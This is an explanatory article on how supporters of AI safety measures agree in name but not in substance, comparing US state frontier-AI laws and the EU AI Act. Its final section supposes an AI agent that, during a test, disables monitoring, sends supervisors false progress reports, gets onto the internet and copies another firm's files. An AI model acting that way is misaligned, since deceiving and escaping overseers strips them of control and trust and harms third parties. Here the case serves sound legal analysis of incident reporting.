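# Nominal and substantive agreement on AI safety measures

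## What it means to agree on a safety measure

People often support the same safety measures by name even when they disagree about how dangerous artificial intelligence is. Transparency, testing, outside auditors, limits on computing power and a pause if AI becomes dangerous all have some supporters who expect a catastrophe and others who expect a fairly ordinary technology. How much these supporters agree in substance depends on what each wants a company or government to do.

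Two invented officials, Rivera and Holt, both tell a newspaper that they back "safety testing" for new AI models. Rivera wants the company to test its own model and publish a report of the results on the day the model goes on sale. Holt wants a licensing system in which the company sends its results to a state agency that can refuse to let the model go on sale. For most models nobody would notice the difference, since the company tests the model, writes up the results and sells it either way. But if a model does badly in its tests, Rivera's rule lets the company sell it anyway as long as it publishes the results, while Holt's lets the agency stop the sale.

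A *label* is the short name under which people support a measure, here "safety testing". *Nominal agreement* is support for the same label by people whose proposals would require different actions. *Substantive agreement* is support for the same required actions in the same situations, whatever people call them. Rivera and Holt agree nominally. The definition of substantive agreement includes "in the same situations" because their two rules require the same actions for a harmless model but different actions for a dangerous one, and the dangerous one is the reason for having a rule.

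In most real cases, agreement is a matter of degree. Even Rivera and Holt share a *common core*, meaning the actions that every proposal under the label would require. In their case, the company must run tests and record the results. Finding the core takes some work because one has to ask what triggers each proposal, who decides, what must happen, and what happens to those who refuse.

### Words, actions and reasons

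Agreement about what to do is also separate from agreement about the facts. *Belief convergence* means that people come to hold the same views about facts, risks or reasons. *Action convergence* means that they come to support or take the same actions, whether or not their beliefs match.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) illustrates the difference between suspending judgment and suspending action with a doctor who must choose between surgery and continued medication for a patient. Her colleagues find it too close to call, so she probably ought to suspend judgment on which treatment is better. But she can't suspend the decision about treatment, because if she investigates for several more days, the patient goes without surgery for those days, and in effect she has chosen. A legislature that is unsure whether AI could cause a catastrophe is in a similar position.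 Its members can stay undecided indefinitely, but every session that ends without a testing law leaves companies free to sell untested models. This is one reason to look for agreement on measures before anyone has settled the facts.

People can agree on the same words but intend different actions. Koch (2025), in *Merely verbal agreement, speaker-meaning, and defective context*, imagines two prime ministers discussing events in a country that belongs to their trading union. Prime minister A, who approves of the events, says that they demand "a strong signal" and means economic benefits. Prime minister B agrees, but means sanctions. Koch calls this *merely verbal agreement*. His definition requires a misunderstanding in which A asserts one thing, B thinks A has asserted another, and B believes the second but not the first. Nominal agreement doesn't require a misunderstanding. Rivera and Holt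 may each know what the other wants and say nothing about it, because a joint statement on "testing" suits them both. In that case, a frank conversation would tell them nothing new, whereas it would show Koch's prime ministers that they disagree.

People can agree on actions without sharing reasons, as two sides of the AI debate did in 2025. That April, *AI 2027* forecast a radical transformation of the world within a decade, while *AI as Normal Technology* forecast gradual change like that brought by electricity and the internet. By November, three *AI 2027* authors and both *AI as Normal Technology* authors had together written *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk. The essay supports laws requiring developers to disclose their safety measures, independent audits of models regularly during training and again at the end, and stronger protection for whistleblowers.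 Its authors could agree on all this without settling whether AI would soon escape human control. Their agreement on checks during training is substantive, because such checks are specific enough to count as an action. But the essay leaves open who appoints the auditors and what happens if they object, so agreement on those points is only nominal, and someone who wants published audits and someone who wants licensing could both sign it.

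People can also share a reason without agreeing on an action. Tegmark (2025), in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, compares two public statements. Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman, who lead Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, signed a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. The 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people, until there was good reason to think it safe and the public wanted it. Tegmark, who campaigned for the 2025 statement, offered it to the chief executives of all the leading US AI companies, and none signed. He sees a split between people who would race to superintelligence safely and people who would not race at all. He thinks the first group tends to favour voluntary commitments, while the second tends to favour binding standards like those for medicines.

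A missing signature is weak evidence of what someone believes. In his post, Tegmark reports that an employee of a top company told him he would sign if he weren't afraid for his career. Below the post, a commenter from OpenAI objected that "superintelligence" has no agreed definition and that a ban would push development into secrecy. The clearest example is another commenter, who shares much of Tegmark's worry but rejects his remedy. This person had signed in 2023 and would happily have signed the first clause of the 2025 text, but refused to let a critical decision depend on polls or a vote.

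The twentieth-century philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. According to a chapter summary from Oxford University Press, he concluded that people who agree completely on the facts may still disagree about ethics. More research on AI risk could therefore bring Rivera and Holt to the same estimate of the danger without bringing them any closer to agreeing on whether the state should be able to refuse a licence.

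### Agreeing on a practice without agreeing on why

The two groups of forecasters reached what legal theory calls an *incompletely theorized agreement*. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) made this idea much of his answer to how law is possible among people, including judges, who disagree sharply about basic values. People agree on a result and a modest explanation for it without settling the deeper theory behind it. For example, people can support the same law protecting endangered species because they think humans have obligations to nature, because those species help keep ecosystems stable, or because an obscure species might provide a medicine. Similarly, people can accept a speed limit of 60 miles an hour, and that it applies to a driver called Jones, without having much of a theory of criminal punishment.

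Sunstein also quotes Justice Stephen Breyer on why the US Sentencing Commission started from past practice instead of working out a rational scale of punishments. Breyer said the commission couldn't work out such a scale because there were good arguments "all over the place pointing in opposite directions". He invited doubters to rank all crimes by the punishment they merit and then compare lists with their friends.

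This is the reverse of nominal agreement. The supporters of the species law agree on what it forbids but have different reasons for wanting it. Rivera and Holt may well share a reason, perhaps protecting the public from dangerous models, but they disagree about what happens to a model that fails.

Sunstein also applied his phrase to agreement on a general principle whose content nobody has settled, as when people favour racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. In an example close to AI policy, legislators were often able to create large regulatory agencies because they agreed that regulation should be "feasible" or "reasonable", or should provide "a margin of safety", and left others to work out what those words required. Sunstein calls such agreements incompletely *specified*, and they closely resemble nominal agreement. Sunstein (2007) argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements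 in Constitutional Law* that agreement on abstractions such as freedom of speech plays a crucial part in making constitutions, and a vague term in AI policy might likewise develop into a rule.

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) is mainly interested in how people who disagree about general principles can still agree on a particular case. He contrasts this with the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, since Rawls was more interested in how people who disagree about particulars can agree on abstractions. Sunstein describes how people who disagree on an abstraction move to a more particular question. In AI policy, that might mean dropping the question of whether AI threatens humanity and asking whether a company must test if a model can help with biological weapons before selling it.

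*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposed this approach for AI policy, where one group of researchers focused on near-term problems and another on long-term ones. For instance, both groups might support more caution in publishing AI research. The near-term group might fear criminal misuse or the abuse of vulnerable people, and the long-term group the open development of far more advanced systems.

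Stix and Maas give a "certification scheme for AI products with safety tests X, Y, Z" as an example of real convergence. They also warn that the approach can produce sloppy agreements, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which is too broad for anyone to act on. They call this outcome the worst of both worlds, because the parties lose some of their ability to argue openly about principles and get no concrete policy in return.

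Even a well-made agreement can break down later, and because the parties have not examined their differences, they may not know when it will. For example, several of Tegmark's commenters argued that campaigners who would never build superintelligence and those who would build it once it was safe want the same thing for now, which is to stop the race. One commenter pointed out that the campaign groups ControlAI, PauseAI and Stop AI differ over what to do after a moratorium begins. If so, their agreement is substantive today but would stop being so once they won a moratorium.

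### Models, tests and moments

When people use the same label for a safety measure, much of their disagreement is about which AI models the rule covers, which tests it requires and when it applies. These models are programs that get their abilities from training. The developer runs huge amounts of data through the model while an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called *weights*, to improve its output. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, so the developer has to test the model to learn what it does.

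A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds one. A model that was at the frontier a year ago may not be now, so a law on frontier models needs a way to specify which models it covers.

One common way to decide which models a rule covers is by *training compute*, the computing power used to train a model. Developers usually count it in operations, the individual calculations that the chips perform. It appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before there is a finished model to test. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Training compute is a rough guide to danger, because better methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations.

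An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. A capability evaluation might check whether the model can help a novice break into a computer network, while a behavioural one might check whether it deceives its users. The results are evidence but fall well short of proof. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of a large international review, notes that evaluations before deployment do not always predict how a model behaves in the real world. Developers also often keep key information to themselves. Rivera and Holt could therefore agree on the test and still disagree about whether the model's score was good enough.

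*Release* means making a model available outside the company that built it. The company may offer it as a chat service, let other firms connect their software to it, or publish the weights so that anyone can download and run the model. The company can later shut down a service, but it can't take back weights that others have downloaded. *Internal use* means use by the company's own staff before the model is released, or without it ever being released.

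Internal use matters because AI companies want their models to do AI research. The joint essay in Asterisk pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were explicitly planning to automate their own research and development as fast as possible. Its authors disagreed about whether this would lead to explosive progress, but all of them thought that rapid gains in secret would be dangerous. Neither Rivera's report nor Holt's licence would address this danger, since both apply when a model goes on sale. If a third official also backs "safety testing" but means tests before a company's own staff start using a model, the term has one more supporter, but the officials agree on no more than they did before.

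### What a count of supporters can hide

In April 2025 a team of US political scientists polled a nationally representative sample about AI. They described the results in the Cobb County Courier under the headline *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. The issue was regulating AI. 65% of Americans said AI will increase the spread of false information, and 56% worried that it will threaten the future of humanity. Someone with the first concern might want a label on every synthetic video, and someone with the second might want Holt's licence, but both can say they favour regulating AI. A legislator therefore can't infer support for a particular bill from such a headline.

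She could be far off, because the same number of members saying they support safety testing can lead to different votes. Suppose that 70 members of a 100-seat legislature say they support it, 40 of them with Rivera's report in mind and 30 with Holt's licence, and that a bill needs 51 votes to pass. Rivera's bill gets 70 votes if Holt's 30 regard the report as a useful first step, but it gets only 40 and fails if they regard it as a sham that would take the pressure off companies. A licensing bill also fails unless at least 21 of Rivera's 40 support it.

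Funders and researchers can make the same mistake, and a vote is less likely to correct them. A foundation that thinks everyone already accepts outside audits may stop funding work on what auditors are allowed to see, although that may be the part still in dispute. A researcher who sorts public statements by the name of the measure they support will find a consensus, which other people will then cite.

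Koch argues that false agreement tends to last because people who think they agree go ahead and act, whereas people who think they disagree stop and talk, which gives them a fair chance of discovering any misunderstanding. In his example, two researchers agree to meet "biweekly". Fred takes this to mean twice a week and books the rooms, while Susan takes it to mean every other week, and they find out when she doesn't turn up. Koch doesn't claim that false agreement does more harm overall than false disagreement. His argument assumes that people are honest and cooperative and have few other ways of learning what their partner thinks, which is only partly true of a legislature. Legislators and lobbyists read each other's drafts, so some false agreements on AI safety will come to light early, when somebody has to write down what the agency may do with a model that fails.

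## Breaking a proposal into trigger, decider, obligation and enforcement

A law on safety testing has to specify four things that a newspaper quote can leave out. The *trigger* is the condition that brings a requirement into force. Under Holt's licence, that is a company's plan to put a new model on sale. The *decider* is the person or body that judges whether a case meets the trigger and what follows, which for Holt is the state agency. The *obligation* is what somebody must, may or must not do once the requirement applies. Holt's companies must test the model and send in the results, and they must not sell a model that the agency has refused. *Enforcement* is how anyone checks compliance and what happens to those who don't comply. Holt hasn't mentioned enforcement. If the agency has no inspectors and can't fine anyone, a company could sell a refused model without penalty.

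Rivera and Holt propose the same trigger and ask for the same tests. Their main disagreement is about whether there should be a decider outside the company, and they would miss it if they spent a meeting arguing about which tests to run.

Scope, timing and exemptions refine the four parts. Scope is which companies and models the rule covers. If Holt's licence covers only sales to the public, a company could still sell an untested model to the army. Timing includes deadlines and what happens when the decider misses one. If the company may sell its model when Holt's agency hasn't answered after 90 days, an understaffed agency turns the licence into something close to Rivera's report. If the company must keep waiting, the same agency has in effect banned new models, although nobody voted for a ban. Some experimental evidence suggests that such defaults matter. *Understanding Institutional Diversity*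 (Ostrom, 2005) describes laboratory work by Charles Plott and two colleagues on groups that had to decide unanimously. The rule for what happened if a group failed to agree determined the result.

An exemption needs its own decider. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, give two examples from treaties. The 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests lets a country withdraw if the country itself decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The European Convention on Human Rights also lets states restrict some rights in an emergency, but a European commission and court supervised their use of that power. A clause that lets an AI company skip its tests in an emergency would probably be a small exemption if a court decides what counts as an emergency, and a very large one if the company does.

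### The grammar of institutions

Ostrom, a political scientist, complained that policy analysts used "slogan words" such as privatization and decentralization instead of working out which rules would change. Her example was Russia and its neighbours, which adopted many Western proposals for a market economy after the Soviet Union collapsed. These proposals produced monopolies and corruption instead of open competition.

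Ten years before Ostrom's book, *A Grammar of Institutions* (Crawford and Ostrom, 1995) offered a way to break such rules into parts. In the revised version in her book, a full rule has five parts: whom it applies to; whether they must, may or must not act; what the action is; when and where the rule applies; and an "or else". A norm lacks the "or else", and a shared strategy also lacks the "must". For example, "Developers must test new models before release, or else the state will fine them" is a rule. Without the threat, it is a norm. "Developers test new models before release" is a shared strategy, which only describes what everyone does and expects others to do. A company that says it supports testing could mean any of the three.

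The book defines an "or else" strictly. People must have decided on the consequence collectively, another rule or norm must permit or require someone to impose it, and somebody must have the job of watching for violations. None of this requires a government. A village that fines people whose animals trample the irrigation channels can meet the standard. A notice to clean up after using an office microwave doesn't, because it leaves open what happens to someone who walks away from their mess. The size of the penalty matters too, so the book counts a speed limit with a small fine and one with the death penalty as quite different rules, even though drivers get the same instruction from both. Likewise, a large company could treat a small enough fine for skipping safety tests as a fee.

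*Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (Frantz and Siddiki, 2020) splits the "when and where" slot into *activation conditions*, which switch a rule on, and *execution constraints*, which limit how people carry it out. If farmers must take inventory "at the close of market each day", the duty is activated when the market closes. If they must take inventory "daily", the duty is always in force and "daily" describes how to meet it. An activation condition is close to what this reference calls a trigger.

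Frantz and Siddiki also cover statements that create bodies and powers, such as one making the Department of Agriculture the certifying authority from 1 January. They treat each "or else" as another rule with its own actor. For example, organic farmers must follow the regulations, or else the certifier must revoke their certificate, or else the department may revoke the certifier's accreditation. Holt's agency may need a similar "or else", since it could fail to act on a bad model just as a company could fail to test one.

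The grammar can be used on promises as well as statutes. *IG Parser* (2025), which describes software for coding texts with the grammar, applies it to any regulating content, public or private, formal or informal. In *The Use of the Institutional Grammar 1.0 for Institutional Analysis*, Pieper, Virgüez and colleagues (2023) reviewed studies that used the original version and found it flexible, especially for work on texts.

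One of its two drawbacks for comparing AI proposals is that it has no slot for the decider. In "developers must test dangerous models", every slot except the "or else" looks full, but the sentence doesn't specify who decides which models are dangerous. An analyst has to look for that elsewhere in the proposal, and may not find it.

The other drawback is how the grammar treats blanks. A statement that names nobody applies to every member of the group, and one that gives no conditions applies at all times and places the rule covers. These defaults are sensible for a village where everyone knows the rules. But if an open letter called on developers to test their models, the defaults would create a duty to test every model anyone trains, including one a student trains for homework, which hardly any signatory would want.

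### The legalization scale

Abbott and colleagues wanted to describe international law without assuming that law needs a sovereign to enforce it. They grade an agreement on three dimensions, which can vary independently. *Obligation* is how firmly the agreement legally binds the parties. *Precision* is how clearly it defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. *Delegation* is how much authority third parties have to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. The four-part method uses "obligation" differently, to mean what the rule requires.

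The nuclear test treaty is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West agreement on security and cooperation, was fairly precise but explicitly not binding. AI measures can vary in the same way. A company can publish a detailed promise that no court will enforce, and a legislature can pass a binding law that requires only "reasonable care".

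The scale is useful mainly because it treats the decider's power as a matter of degree. Abbott and colleagues' range for settling disputes runs from pure political bargaining, through mediation and non-binding arbitration, to courts whose decisions bind the parties. Two people who both want "an independent body" to review dangerous models could be thinking of opposite ends of that range.

The scale deliberately leaves out the content of the rules and how strict they are. A ban on training any more frontier models and a duty to email the regulator each new model's name could score the same on all three dimensions. A precise rule can also be less strict than a vague one, as an example from Abbott and colleagues shows. If drivers normally do 50 miles per hour and take "slowly" to mean 10 less than usual, a sign saying "drive slowly" will slow them down more than a speed limit of 55.

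An increase in one dimension can also reduce another. *The Concept of International Delegation* notes that precision indicates a high level of legalization but may indicate a low level of delegation, presumably because a detailed text leaves the delegate less to decide. At the 1998 conference on an international criminal court, the United States wanted precise definitions of each offence to avoid a broad delegation of authority. Someone who distrusts Holt's agency might ask for a very detailed testing law for the same reason.

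### Counting the situations where two proposals agree

It helps to treat each proposal as a mathematical function, because neither the grammar nor the scale gives a way to work out how far two whole proposals agree. The input is a situation, and the output is the set of actions the proposal requires in it. Refraining from something counts as an action, so the set can include "don't sell this model".

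Now list the situations that matter and give each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The *overlap* of two proposals is the total weight of the situations in which they require the same actions. For proposals P and Q, with w(s) as the weight of situation s:

overlap(P, Q) = the sum of w(s) over every s where P(s) = Q(s)

The common core comes from a different operation, the intersection of the required actions in each situation:

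core(s) = P₁(s) ∩ P₂(s) ∩ … ∩ Pₙ(s)

Suppose Rivera, Holt and two more invented officials, Osman and Baird, all say they want companies to "test dangerous models before release". Rivera's report and Holt's licence work as before, and both cover every new model. Osman would also require companies to test every new model, but to hold back any that they themselves judge dangerous. Baird wants Holt's system, but only for models above a compute threshold.

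This example uses five hypothetical models. Everyone would interpret the test results the same way for four of them, but the company would call the fifth safe and the agency would call it dangerous. For simplicity, the table counts only testing and holding back a model as actions.

| Model | Rivera | Osman | Holt | Baird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, harmless | test | test | test | test |
| Large, dangerous | test | test, hold back | test, hold back | test, hold back |
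| Large, disputed | test | test | test, hold back | test, hold back |
| Small, harmless | test | test | test | nothing |
| Small, dangerous | test | test, hold back | test, hold back | nothing |

With equal weights, Rivera and Holt overlap by 2/5, or 40%, because they match only on the two harmless models. Osman and Holt match on everything except the disputed model, which gives them 80%. All four officials require identical actions only for the large, harmless model. The common core is bigger than that, since every version requires the company to test all three large models. But it doesn't include holding back any model, even the large one that everyone agrees is dangerous.

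These figures depend heavily on the weights. Suppose that of every 100 new models, 90 are small and harmless, 6 are large and harmless, 2 are small and dangerous, 1 is large and dangerous and 1 is large and disputed. A company's lawyers could use those numbers as weights to see how often the choice of rule would affect them. Someone mainly worried about disasters might ignore the harmless models and put half the weight on large, dangerous models and a quarter each on large, disputed models and small, dangerous ones.

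| Pair | Equal weights | By number of models | By danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and Osman | 60% | 97% | 25% |
| Rivera and Holt | 40% | 96% | 0% |
| Rivera and Baird | 20% | 6% | 0% |
| Osman and Holt | 80% | 99% | 75% |
| Osman and Baird | 40% | 7% | 50% |
| Holt and Baird | 60% | 8% | 75% |

Holt is very close to Rivera and far from Baird if we count models, but the reverse is true if we weight them by danger. Neither weighting is a mistake, but people who disagree about AI risk will tend to choose different ones, so some of their disagreement about the facts will affect how much they think they agree on measures. This could occasionally help them bargain. If Rivera thinks dangerous models hardly ever turn up, Rivera should also expect Holt's licence to hardly ever stop a sale, so the main drawbacks of accepting it would be delay and the risk that the agency makes mistakes.

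The overlap also depends on which situations are listed. If three small, harmless models, say a translator, a coding assistant and a homework tutor, replace the single one, the overlap between Rivera and Holt rises from 40% to 57% (4/7) with equal weights, although neither proposal has changed. How the actions are described matters too. If sending results to an agency and publishing them count as different actions, Rivera and Holt don't match on any of the five models. It therefore seems best to show the table of situations alongside any percentage, and to compare percentages only when they come from the same list.

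All five cases also assume that companies obey. To cover enforcement, one can add a case in which a company sells a model without testing it, and ask what each proposal requires the authorities to do. Two officials whose versions match on every other line might disagree here, with one wanting a fine and the other an order to take the model off sale.

### Nested, rival and unset

Two proposals with low overlap may still be easy to reconcile. One proposal is *nested* in another if the second requires everything the first does in every situation, and more in at least one. In the table, Rivera's version is nested in Osman's, and Osman's is nested in Holt's. Baird's is also nested in Holt's, so a company that follows Holt's rule satisfies all four. Neither Baird's nor Rivera's is nested in the other, because Baird's is stricter on the large, dangerous model and Rivera's is stricter on the small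 one.

When proposals are nested, the parties can enact the smaller one now and keep arguing about the rest. The remaining disagreement can still be important. Rivera, for example, may object specifically to Holt's power to stop a sale.

Two proposals are *rivals* if complying with one means violating the other. For instance, one official might want companies to publish full test results so that outsiders can check them, while another wants the results kept secret because they would help someone build a weapon. No company can do both, even though both officials want "responsible reporting of test results".

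Permissions can also bring two proposals into conflict, though less obviously. Ostrom, following the economist John R. Commons, points out that a permission becomes a right only when somebody else has a duty to respect it. Rivera's rule permits a company to sell a model that did badly in its tests. If that is all it does, Holt's agency can still forbid the sale, and a company that obeys the agency breaks neither rule. But if Rivera's bill also bars the state from stopping a sale once the company has published its results, the agency can't refuse a licence without breaking Rivera's law.

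A part of a proposal is *unset* if the text doesn't settle it. An unset part counts as neither agreement nor disagreement. Baird's version clearly excludes small models, so its treatment of them is a deliberate limit, not an unset part. Suppose an early draft of Holt's bill doesn't specify whether it covers small models. The draft agrees with Rivera's version on one large model, disagrees on two and leaves two small models unset. If all five models have equal weight, the final overlap between the two could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. For the draft and Baird's version, the range is 60% to 100%. Reporting the range is more honest than guessing how the unset parts will be settled.

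It also helps to distinguish "unset" from "not yet checked". Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, make a similar distinction for laws, recording a "confirmed absence" only after a completed search and marking other gaps as uncertain.

### Should early proposals leave parts unset?

One might object that this method marks proposals down for being early. Nobody knows which tests will matter for models three years from now, and a campaign that insists on settling every detail may never assemble a coalition. Abbott and colleagues give this objection some support when they say that vagueness in treaties is usually a deliberate political choice, not bad drafting. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, also argue that states, firms and activists often prefer softer arrangements,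 with less precision, weaker obligations or less delegation.

The objection seems right about the obligation and weaker about the decider. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans conspiracies "in restraint of trade" without listing them. That works because courts can apply the phrase case by case and build up precedents. Europe's original competition rules combined a specific ban with a general standard. They banned price-fixing agreements by name, because the drafters could foresee those, and gave the European Court a general standard to apply to agreements that distorted competition in other ways. An AI law could likewise name help with biological weapons as a reason to refuse a licence and leave an agency to judge dangers nobody has foreseen.

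If the decider is also left unset, someone will still have to interpret the vague words. Abbott and colleagues observe that where courts and agencies are weak, as in most of international relations, the parties themselves usually interpret the norms meant to govern them. In AI, those parties would probably be the developers. A bill that says only that companies must not release "unreasonably dangerous" models would in practice start out close to Osman's version, whatever its supporters intended. So there is a decent case for naming the decider early, even if the pass mark has to be set later.

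A text that leaves both the obligation and the decider open can still lead quickly to a strict agreement, as happened with the protection of the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 bound its parties, but mostly in general language and without an independent body to interpret it. Two years later the Montreal Protocol added precise and detailed rules, though it also delegated little authority. Even so, an accurate comparison of the parties' positions in 1986 would have recorded that they agreed on protecting the ozone layer but had not yet settled most of what each of them must do.

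## Transparency, from model cards to disclosure required by law

People who call for transparency from AI companies may want anything from a page of basic facts about each model to a confidential report to the state when something goes wrong. A company can provide some of this information and withhold the rest.

### What a company might disclose

The oldest version is the *model card*, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed in 2019. It is a short document meant to accompany a trained model and explain what the model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Frontier developers now publish longer versions, often called *system cards*, which usually report some safety tests as well. They began doing so voluntarily and chose which tests to include.

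The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has proposed giving each model a label like the one on a food packet, with a few basic facts. California's disclosure law, SB 53, includes a similarly short list. According to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), any company that releases a frontier model must publish its website address, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. These facts might be useful to a customer, but they wouldn't help anyone judge whether the model could assist with a biological weapon.

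A *safety framework* is more informative. In it, a company explains which abilities it would treat as dangerous, how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one. All twelve described safeguards for models in use, but only nine gave conditions for halting a release and only eight for halting development. Two officials who both want companies to "publish a safety framework" could therefore have different documents in mind.

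Frameworks describe a company's plans, and *incident reports* describe what went wrong. *Whistleblower protection* helps employees report what the company leaves out of both. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. They can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large companies must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. But the law adds no protection for employees who talk to a newspaper, and those in other jobs, such as sales, have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

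Finally, a company may have to make *confidential disclosures* to a regulator. Under SB 53, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. This is probably the most intrusive duty on the list, since it covers models the company may never release. The public also learns less from it than from a model card, because the law exempts these summaries from public records requests.

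### What the laws require

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, so neither is binding as of early December 2026. New York's governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois's governor has signed SB 315 (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*), but its requirements for a safety framework and an outside audit don't begin until 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

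The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. A Code of Practice describes these duties in more detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
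|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same | Over 10²⁵ operations for the duties on "systemic risk" |
| Published documents | Safety framework; report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a yearly outside audit | Summary of training data; summaries of safety documents where needed to deal with the risk |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
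| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

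The three state laws also require a company to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The state laws share most of their wording, including the definition of *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The definition would not cover a model that gives thousands of people bad medical advice one at a time.

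The threshold includes operations used to modify a model after its original training. Compute is still only a rough guide to danger. By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can change it.

Enforcement has a less obvious gap. Every frontier developer must report serious incidents, but all three state laws set their main civil penalties only for *large* frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A start-up that trained a model above the threshold and did not report a serious incident would break the law without facing these penalties. In Crawford and Ostrom's terms, its duty to report comes close to being a norm, because it lacks an "or else".

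The states also leave the content of a safety framework largely to the company. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 called it a "light-touch" bill that required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, without setting standards for their plans. The final law lists ten topics the framework must cover, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the security of unreleased weights. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same ten topics but requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each one.

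SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it doesn't. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, which is a real gain. But the developer can weaken the promise as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that a review by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier commitments. SB 53 makes such changes easier to notice but does little to prevent them. It may also give companies a reason to write vaguely, since a specific promise is easier to break.

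The EU's Code is more precise about content. One of its measures, which METR quotes, requires companies to define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one level that the model hasn't reached. Companies send the full framework and the report on each model to the AI Office, which therefore sees more than the public does.

Penalties differ even more. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue would face a maximum of $1 million for one violation in California, or 0.005% of its revenue. The EU's maximum for the same company would be about $600 million. Fines for multiple violations can add up, and few companies want the publicity of a lawsuit from an Attorney General, so the state penalties give companies some reason to comply. But a company might still choose to risk a fine rather than disclose something embarrassing.

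New York and Illinois add a requirement a little like Holt's licence. Before developing or operating a frontier model in either state, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the cost of running the law. The statement lists the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts. Neither law lets the agency reject a company because its model is dangerous, so the requirement is closer to registration than to a safety test.

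### An agent that escapes from a test

Suppose a large developer is testing an AI agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer by itself. Its underlying model is already on sale in all three states and in Europe. During a routine programming test, the agent switches off part of the monitoring software, sends its supervisors false progress reports, gets onto the internet and copies files from another company's server. Nobody is hurt. Staff discover this at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, when all four regimes will be in force.

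The company first has to decide whether this is a *critical safety incident*. Three of the four kinds listed in the state laws require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, so they don't apply here. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

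The agent did deceive its developer, and nobody designed the programming test to provoke deception. It is much less clear whether catastrophic risk has materially increased. The safety team might think it has, because the agent could do the same thing to a power grid, while the company's lawyers might reply that it copied only some unimportant files. Under the state laws, the company makes this judgment first, and an Attorney General could disagree only after finding out about the escape.

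Small changes to the story matter a lot. If the agent had found an unlocked route to the internet and used it without deceiving anyone, the fourth definition wouldn't apply, even though the agent would still have stolen the files. If the company had designed the test to see whether the agent would deceive its monitors, the exemption for tests would probably cover the deception inside the test, but it's unclear whether it would cover what the agent did after getting out.

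If the company decides that the escape counts, these are its deadlines:

| Regime | Whom the company must tell | Deadline | What the public is due to receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 16 March | Anonymized summary, probably in January 2028 |
| New York | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 9 a.m. on 4 March | Anonymized summary, probably in January 2028 |
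| Illinois | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 9 a.m. on 4 March | Anonymized summary by January 2029 |
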